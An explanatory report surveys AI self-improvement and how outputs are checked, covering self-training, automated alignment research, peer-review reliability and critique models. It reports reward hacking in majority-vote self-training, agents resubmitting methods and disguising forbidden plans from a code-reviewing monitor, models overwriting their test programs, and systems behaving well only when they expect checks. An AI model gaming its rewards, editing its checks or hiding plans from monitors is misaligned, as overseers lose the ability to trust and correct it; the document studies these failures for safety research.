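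Commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score about half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the model checks one correct score and one wrong one, and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest it accepts both or neither.

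These results don't necessarily conflict with the trivia results. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on candidate answers that someone else supplied, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could use the factual gap to improve themselves.

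They also found that after they retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. The training texts contained no statement that the old answer had become false, and news about real changes often doesn't either. A model that used these verdicts to select its training data could therefore approve outdated facts.

### Why the gains run out

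When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap almost disappeared after two or three rounds in every case. Part of the early gain came from the models learning to put answers in the required format. With each round, the models became more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few attempts, but less likely to produce one in many attempts. We would expect this from the trap problem, because the loop removes correct answers that the model rarely gives and fails to recognise.

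Combining different kinds of check helps a little. When Qwen-2 72B kept only answers that passed three kinds of check, its gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. The checks did not all miss the same errors.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose equations for the slowdown. They measure uncertainty by how improbable the model considers its own answers, so lower is better. U is the uncertainty of a single answer, V is the uncertainty of the answer the model selects from several, and G = U − V. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap:

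dU/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b and α is larger than β.

The solution is an exponential curve in which the gap shrinks quickly at first, then more slowly, towards a limit of b/k. Suppose b is zero, U starts at 5 and V at 4, and U falls three times as fast as V. They meet when U has fallen by 1.5 and V by 0.5, so both end at 3.5. With the same starting V, a wider initial gap would let the model reach a lower final uncertainty.

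Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, for ten rounds, and exponential curves fitted the results closely. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on one set of mathematics problems that it was also training on. The close fit only modestly supports the theory, since many processes that level off look roughly exponential. Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability, because a model can become very sure of a wrong answer, but Sun and colleagues checked accuracy separately and found that it improved as uncertainty fell.

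*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-checking with training on known solutions. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because her statement would then be false. So she is a knave, her statement is a lie, and Bob must be a knight. Larger puzzles have up to eight people.

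The model judged each of its answers several times. Qi and colleagues kept the answers on which its verdicts mostly agreed, then trained it to prefer those it had judged correct. They did this with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and varied the procedure:

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-checking | 40.7% |
| Self-checking, with revision after feedback | 42.2% |
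| Three rounds of self-checking | 44.1% |
| Self-checking, easy puzzles before harder ones | 44.8% |
| One round with known solutions | 46.6% |
| Known solutions, easy puzzles before harder ones | 53.3% |

Self-checking helped, but the best version still scored 8.5 points below the best result with known solutions. Self-checking made single answers more accurate but hardly changed the chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more confident in solutions it could already reach.

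The gap was much smaller for Gemma 3 12B. Self-checking with revision took it from 47.5% to 52.8%, and one round of training on known solutions took it to 53.6%. This is encouraging for larger models, but the 4B model gained a lot from another round of training on known solutions. Revision didn't improve a model with 1 billion parameters.

The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on more open-ended questions, including some that ask for proofs and have no automatic check. Its scores on two standard mathematics tests rose by 1.6 and 2.9 points. Qi and colleagues suspect the gains were smaller because the model couldn't reliably tell a plausible flawed argument from a sound one, but acknowledge that the change in questions may also be responsible.

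Some outside information can raise the limit. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the small models' selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the harder set of mathematics problems, this raised final accuracy by 1 to 3 points over self-improvement alone, and the timing of the outside answers made little difference. In the puzzle experiments, a round of self-checking followed by a round with known solutions reached 53.3%, while the reverse order reached at most 48.0%. This suggests that timing can matter, but the later round always used the harder puzzles, so the difference may be due to which puzzles had known solutions.

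### Agreement as a reward

Most of these experiments ran for only a few rounds. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own verdicts for hundreds of steps. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and 0 if it didn't.

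At first this worked well. At its best, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on three mathematics competitions it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. With the hardest set, of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

On that hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. All 32 answers then agreed, so they all earned full reward. On one of the easier sets, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the problems.

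Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, and point out that it is an optimal response to the reward. Agreement was a good proxy for correctness at first because the model's correct answers tended to match, while many of its mistakes didn't. But the same model produced both the answers and the vote, so every change to the generator also changed the verifier. The model could gain reward by solving the problems or by making the vote unanimous, which was easier on hard problems.

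Three remedies worked in these experiments:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a few problems with known answers were enough to show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of the training set, or about 170 problems.
- **Fixing the votes.** They recorded the original model's most common answers and used those as the answer key throughout. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
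- **Using easier problems.** Training on only the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training with correct answers on the full set. Choosing the problems on which the model agreed with itself most worked too, and needed no answer key.

Keeping the votes fixed works because the model can no longer change what it is judged against. But the votes can still be wrong, and on a trap problem the model would keep learning the same mistake. The experiments used only one model, from a family that learned well in another study even when 40% of its rewards were reversed, so other models might gain less from agreement.

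### Verifier's law and the faults in a check

Wei's verifier's law is the prediction that AI trained this way will solve every solvable task whose solutions are easy to check. Wei sets five conditions for such a task: the quality of a solution is objective, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. A pass-or-fail check doesn't rank individual solutions, but Wei notes that averaging its verdicts over many examples gives a usable scale.

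Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those proposed so far. This pattern is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability. Wei acknowledges that a benchmark that was hard to check would have been unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't easily tell whether AI would have done worse on them.

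Verifiable tasks can still be vulnerable to Goodhart's law if the verifier accepts some wrong answers. Producing an answer that the verifier accepts is then a separate task from the intended one, and it meets Wei's conditions at least as well. Nobody can dispute whether an answer was accepted, the check is just as fast, and there is no noise because acceptance is the whole goal. By Wei's reasoning, AI should learn to produce answers that the verifier accepts. It will learn the intended task only if giving correct answers is the easiest way to get accepted.

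Speed, scale and a continuous reward make it easier to optimise hard for a verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. The optimisation stays on target only if noise is low, and a developer can measure noise only on existing answers. Self-agreement was fast to check, could run on thousands of answers, and tracked correctness well when training began. It stopped tracking correctness because training produced kinds of answers the model had not given before. A safer condition would require the verdict to track quality on the answers that training will produce, which is much harder to test in advance.

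The law is therefore a plausible guide to which tasks AI will learn to score well on. Whether a high score means that AI has solved the task depends on the verifier, and well-known self-improving designs use very different verifiers.

### A proof before every change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) has the strictest verifier. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A formula written in advance defines that value.

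Such a proof covers everything the new code might do under the machine's formal assumptions. If those assumptions are true and the proof checker is sound, the machine can't adopt a rewrite that makes it worse by its own formula, however hard it searches. But it can still optimize a badly written formula, just as a Lean checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

The other difficulty is finding the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that without restrictive assumptions it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests may help a programming agent in one set-up but confuse an agent in another. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem. A Gödel machine would therefore have to reject the tool even if it would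 help. In practice, the machine would be very safe as judged by its own formula but might hardly ever improve.

### An exact score for each candidate

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, searches for solutions to problems that a program can score. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate solution is a list of positions and angles. A program can confirm that no small hexagons overlap or stick out, then calculate the size of the outer one.

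If the checking program is correct, a candidate that passes does fit, and anyone can check it again without trusting the system that found it. Overfitting, which means doing well on familiar examples and badly on new ones, isn't a concern either. Wei points out that when a problem is unsolved and valuable, the whole aim is to solve that one problem.

The score doesn't prove that no smaller hexagon exists, because that is a claim about every possible arrangement. The scoring program also has to be exact. Computers round numbers, so the program's author may decide to ignore overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit. A thorough search for the smallest hexagon will then tend to find arrangements that overlap by nearly that amount. The author can prevent this by using exact arithmetic, or by enlarging the outer hexagon slightly at the end and checking again with no overlap allowed.

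Wei credits AlphaEvolve with operational as well as mathematical innovations. In practical work, an exact score may not measure the goal. For example, a simulator could measure exactly how well a delivery schedule works in the simulation, but that score would be accurate for real vans only as far as the simulator resembled the roads.

### Benchmark tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple programming agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated these steps 80 times:

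1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it study the records of its own benchmark attempts and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have it write that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The system changed only the tools and working methods around the underlying language model, not the model itself. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks used from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. One of the system's changes was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which makes use of the generation-verification gap. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress levelled off early.

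A test result shows only that one version passed certain tests on certain tasks, which guarantees much less than a proof. The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one later. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, at steps 4 and 56. A Gödel machine would not have made either change unless it could prove that the change would lead to better results later.

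Selecting agents by their test scores also inflates those scores. Zhang and colleagues used 50 tasks from another benchmark, Polyglot, to guide the search. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, solved about 14% of both. With only 50 tasks, the seven-point drop could be chance, but regressional Goodhart does predict a drop.

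Most of the improvement was real, judging by other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent. When both ran on a newer Claude model, it scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19.0%. This is good evidence that the system had not merely learned the quirks of one benchmark. But both benchmarks judge code by running tests, so neither would reveal a decline in qualities the tests do not measure, such as security. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified also accepted wrong patches, and others rejected correct ones.

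Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at improving its own code, since that is a programming task too. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, and a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures the ability to improve separately. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports that the system guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

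Errors in the tests can also build up. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety or robustness, each generation could move further from what people intended, because every agent starts from code selected in earlier rounds. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments, recorded every change, and reported no sign of harmful behaviour in the resulting agents.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems such as Hyperagents also made the procedure for self-modification editable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. A system that can edit its own tests can raise its score by weakening them, as some models did in the *Countdown-Code* experiments when they could overwrite the program that tested their work.

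## Automated research and the checking of its results

The Darwin Gödel Machine could evaluate each new agent by running tests, but most research has no test that settles whether it is right. Leike nevertheless proposes that AI systems do much of alignment research. People aided by other AI systems would evaluate it, and developers would use the accepted results to align the next, more capable systems. If evaluating research takes nearly as much work as doing it, people gain little by handing it to AI. If the evaluation is inaccurate, mistakes end up in the systems that do the next round of research.

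### What people would hand over

Leike, then at OpenAI, explained the plan to Daniel Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He divided the work into ordinary engineering, such as coding and running an experiment, and deciding what to do, such as working out which experiments would improve the oversight of AI systems. He expected AI companies to automate the engineering anyway, so he thought alignment researchers should concentrate on automating the decisions.

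Each task could be small, such as reading the team's latest paper and suggesting the next experiment. In training, people would reward a suggestion if it looked better than any direction they could have thought of, without the long wait for the project to finish. This makes a researcher's first impression the proxy, so the system may learn to propose projects that merely sound good. As a safeguard, Leike proposes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* to distrust the model and discard any work that people can't rigorously evaluate.

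Evaluation also limits how much faster research could go. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to judge, a researcher who only judges can judge about 83 papers in the time it would take to write one. If judging a paper properly takes 200 hours, that falls to five.

### Recursive reward modelling

People can't judge all research unaided, so Leike's plan needs a way to extend their judgement. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward from people's reactions, since users often can't write down what they want. Recursive reward modelling applies this to tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the method works roughly like this:

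1. People judge work on tasks that they can evaluate without help. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training against it produces a first agent, A₀.
2. People move to a harder task and use A₀ to help them evaluate work on it.
3. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and training against it produces A₁.
4. A₁ helps people evaluate still harder work, which produces A₂, and so on.

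For example, A₀ might be good at finding mistakes in short pieces of code. With its help, people could judge the experiments that A₁ learns to run, and with A₁'s help they could judge whole papers written by A₂.

At every step, a person with a weaker assistant has to judge a stronger generator, which is possible only if judging takes less skill than producing. If judging took as much skill, a person with A₀ could not reliably evaluate work better than the two of them could produce together, and A₁ would have nothing to learn from.

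The judgements must also be accurate, because mistakes carry over from one round to the next. If A₁ earns reward for reports that gloss over failed experiments, it may be bad at helping people spot the same problem in A₂'s reports. If each round has a 95% chance of leaving the evaluation sound, the chance that it is still sound after ten rounds is about 60%. Leike suggests that people evaluate the assistants' contributions separately, so that every judgement can be traced back to one a human made. He expects the method to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

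He also describes a case where it would fail. Suppose an AI system predicts very accurately how drugs affect the body but can't explain its predictions. People with an equally capable assistant still couldn't tell whether the system's new drug was safe without a human trial, and a trial might miss side effects that take many years to appear.

A milder version of the problem arises if a model writes a program that works only if a certain large number is prime. The model's guess that the number is prime may be reliable, but there is no evidence for it. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and people can then reject the program, even if the number is prime. This protects soundness by giving up some completeness. Leike calls the loss from rejecting good work an "alignment tax" and thinks research can tolerate it better than a commercial product can, because an automated researcher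 doesn't have to compete for customers.

### How far reviewers agree

Leike's most specific evidence that people can evaluate research comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight". He calls this an incredibly high rate of agreement for so little effort.

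Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a peer-review experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In 2021, they chose a tenth of a machine learning conference's submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, 203 received conflicting decisions.

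Committees that decided by lottery would also agree quite often, because both would reject most papers. If each accepts a share q of the papers at random, then

chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Two committees that each accepted 25% of papers independently at random would agree on an expected 62.5% of decisions (0.0625 + 0.5625). The committees in 2021 accepted 22.7% on average, which raises the expected chance agreement to 64.9%. A 2014 experiment used 166 papers.

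| Decision | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Talk or spotlight, 2021 | about 94% | about 94% |

The 77% agreement is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 94% is almost meaningless, because the committees agreed on most papers only because so few were serious candidates for a talk or spotlight. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

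A top rating was little better than an ordinary acceptance at predicting whether the other committee would accept a paper. Of the 54 top ratings, 26 (48%) went to papers that the other committee rejected outright, compared with 51% of ordinary acceptances. Anyone who used reviewers like these to pick the very best of many AI-written papers would be relying on their least informative ratings. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

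Some of Leike's claim still holds, because twelve hours of reviewing does provide information. One committee accepted 49% of the papers the other accepted, but only 15% of those the other rejected. Many disagreements were over borderline papers, and counting those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The noise doesn't seem peculiar to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviews at another AI conference, simulated pairs of committees and found about the same disagreement rate as the 2021 experiment.

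Even if the committees had agreed on every paper, their decisions could have been wrong. In some of the conflicts, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. If both had missed it, the paper would have counted as an agreement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line. So the experiment is decent evidence that judging a paper takes much less effort than writing one, but weak evidence that the judgements are accurate enough to train against.

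### Whether human research would fail too

Leike argues that if nobody could evaluate research, human research would be in trouble too. This counts against the extreme view that nobody can tell good research from bad, since scientists adopt one another's ideas and seem to choose much better than chance. But it doesn't show that alignment research is easy to evaluate. Human alignment research may be in trouble, and Leike himself writes that the field largely disagrees about whether any conceptual work has made real progress.

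In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still find out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to have invented it. Evidence about the process is much weaker when the work comes from an AI system whose abilities and aims are uncertain, so people have to rely more on the work itself.

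Human science also benefits from time, because a false result often comes to light when other people try to build on it, perhaps years later. If developers quickly use a mistaken alignment result to train a more powerful system, they may discover the mistake too late. The success of human science is therefore some reason for optimism, but mainly about research that people can test before relying on it.

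### Experiments, proofs and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality. The research that is easiest to judge only has to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people can ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory's predictions came true, and in mathematics they can check the proofs. He calls the hardest kind conceptual research. It makes no predictions that anyone can test yet, and no proof can settle it, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith finds the record of philosophy, futurism and political debate discouraging in this respect.

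Research can become easier to evaluate as evidence becomes available. Einstein's general theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but astronomers could check it against observations because it accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

In alignment, an experiment on whether a training method makes a model lie less is empirical. An argument that a company's precautions will keep a new kind of system under control is much more conceptual, since nobody wants to test it by letting the precautions fail. But Carlsmith notes that rocket and nuclear engineers also have to justify designs they can't safely test by letting them fail, and they do so by extending a large body of experimental knowledge. Mathematics doesn't always make conceptual work easier to judge, because often the main contribution is the claim that a formal definition captures something important, which a proof checker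 can't assess.

Carlsmith suggests ways for empirical research to help people evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could insert errors into philosophical arguments and measure how often people with AI assistance find them. They could also train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to help judge how far to trust it on problems that people can't check.

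Both tests would be useful, but they assume that the cases people can check resemble the ones they can't. A planted error may be easier to find than a mistake the system made because the mistake seemed plausible. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the second test fails if a system deliberately behaves well on the problems it expects people to check.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment researchers haven't yet had to work without reliable checks. At present, a person can read a record of what a model did, decide whether it behaved badly, and use that judgement to correct the model. When a system is more intelligent than the people overseeing it, its work may be too complex for them to follow and its faults too subtle to notice. The misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to recognise, partly because the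 models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, so success in correcting it is limited evidence that subtler misbehaviour can be corrected.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he doesn't think it excuses people from working on the hard problems. The automated researcher has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of those problems. And people who have never worked on them won't be able to tell it how well it is doing. If so, people can't simply shift their effort from producing research to evaluating it, because doing research is partly how they learn to evaluate it.

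### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research comes from problems for which there is already a way to score solutions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten such problems, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

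A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks. It calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 80% on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

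On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In nearly all cases, the selected methods reduced the problem in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence that several varied checks can keep moderate optimisation directed at the intended goal where a single check would fail.

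Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems the researchers addressed, the best automated method beat the best human idea, which the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The winning automated score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so regressional Goodhart probably inflated it.

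Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. One resubmission reached the top three, but none of the 39 became a reported result. An AI monitor identified the cheating and may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

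In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training. This resembles Leike's plan of using one system to align a stronger one. But Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten known problems, so the score is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

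Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people can already measure. For harder research, they refer to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous when flawed human judgement lets its errors pass unnoticed.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on research where no program could score the result. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning and additional credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then judged the results.

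The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it a huge leap to conclude from a few failed attempts that no such method exists.

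The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviewer was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear reject. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

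When the reviews were negative, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims without returning to the underlying problem. Accurate reviews didn't improve the research because the agents couldn't work out how to respond to them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also acknowledge that several of them already doubted that AI would soon automate its own development.

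The same model made steady progress in Chen and colleagues' study, where it had a reliable score, and failed in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where it had none, although the tasks differed in other ways too. Checking also took much more work in the second study. Chen's agents could have each method scored automatically, while Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because a thorough evaluation required experts on the exact question and took them days. The agent needed six days to write a paper and an expert needed several to judge it, so checking was not much faster than writing.

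### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

Some open questions in mathematics take experts months or years to answer, but a computer can check an answer that is fully formal. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean.

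Anyone can run the checker on those results, and the main remaining question about correctness is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For the other 58%, a specialist has to follow the argument, which can be unusually hard when an AI wrote the proof. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, who helped run the First Proof test of AI on ten research problems, describes mistakes that no human who understood the terms would make. Readers can usually assume some competence when a human author uses difficult terms correctly, but they can't assume it with these models.

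Errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. The 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this counts only those with faults that somebody had found and acted on by then. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the errors, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

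At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Reviewing all 722 manuscripts at 12 hours each would take one person more than 8,600 hours, or over four years of full-time work, and major mathematical results usually take much longer than 12 hours to review.

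Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. By the acceptance formula, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends partly on how often the model fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote one proof for each of 4,000 problems, 400 of them were correct, and an informal check accepted 95% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. The check would accept 380 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If only 200 were correct, the share would be 29%. Readers therefore need to know the failure rate to judge the unformalised results. The failure rate makes no difference if the proof checker is sound and the formal statement is correct.

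A company can choose to publish only what it has formalised. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Formalising needn't take longer than finding the proof. For its disputed solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, OpenAI said the model needed about 88 hours to develop the argument and 17 to formalise and verify it. If other results are similar, a developer could require machine-checked proofs without adding much time, though some fields have much less existing Lean code to build on.

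A correct proof may still be of little use to other mathematicians. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid, but not that it explains anything or that the question was worth asking.

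In 2022, Leike cited a theorem-proving engine as a fairly safe AI system that could help with alignment, because a proof checker would catch its mistakes. The mathematics results make such an engine look much more realistic. It could prove, for example, that a program has a certain security property, though people would still have to decide whether that property was the one that mattered.

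## Critiques, debate and proofs that make outputs easier to check

Computers could check many of OpenAI's mathematical results only because the model had written the proofs in Lean as well as in English. How easy work is to check depends partly on what comes with it. Developers can try to make checking easier relative to producing by having a second model look for flaws, having two models debate, training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can follow, or requiring a formal proof.

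### Flaws that a person can confirm

A critique model points out specific flaws in a piece of work, and a person then decides whether each one is real. This helps reviewers who would otherwise miss them because they lack time or attention. Someone reading a 20-page contract may not notice that two clauses contradict each other, but can confirm it in a minute once told which two.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early test of model-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to list every flaw they could find in the summaries. People who also saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra ones were minor.

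In a harder version, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found it 27% of the time on their own and still only 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with them, so the critiques didn't make reviewers much more likely to report false flaws.

A critic may also fail to mention a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues had models choose between answers in two ways, by judging whether each answer contained a flaw and by writing out what the flaw was. The models chose better when they only judged, which suggests that they knew relevant things they left out of their critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods showed no clear sign of shrinking. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called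 the gap surprisingly small, but he found it worrying that it didn't shrink in larger models.

Later work at OpenAI moved from summaries to code. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes critics trained on programs into which people had inserted bugs. These critics missed far fewer inserted bugs than an ordinary chatbot did, though the test bugs were of the same kind as those in training. In the more important experiment, people tried to identify programs that failed their tests, without being able to run the programs. They did better on average with a critic, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

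### Whether finding flaws is enough

Christiano argues for leaving the search for flaws to AI systems, since people can usually confirm a correctly reported flaw easily. His critics answer that confirming flaws one by one never shows that none are left.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. A medical test can avoid missing cases by calling everyone ill, or avoid false alarms by calling everyone healthy, but avoiding both errors is much harder. Someone who fixes one reported problem at a time might therefore go back and forth between the two errors without improving the test.

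Wentworth expects that flaws people can't confirm will mostly go unnoticed, and he cites jury trials as indirect evidence. He considers such trials very unreliable, and infers that jurors may be unable to recognise a hole in one side's case even after the opposing lawyer exposes it. Another participant doubted this explanation, since juries can decide badly for other reasons.

Planted flaws can partly settle this, because whoever planted a flaw knows about it even if every reviewer misses it. The 45% result shows that critiques help reviewers find such flaws but still leave many unfound. It doesn't separate cases in which no critique mentioned the flaw from cases in which one did and the reviewer rejected it. Researchers could measure how often reviewers reject a correct critique by always showing them one, and that figure would bear directly on Christiano's claim.

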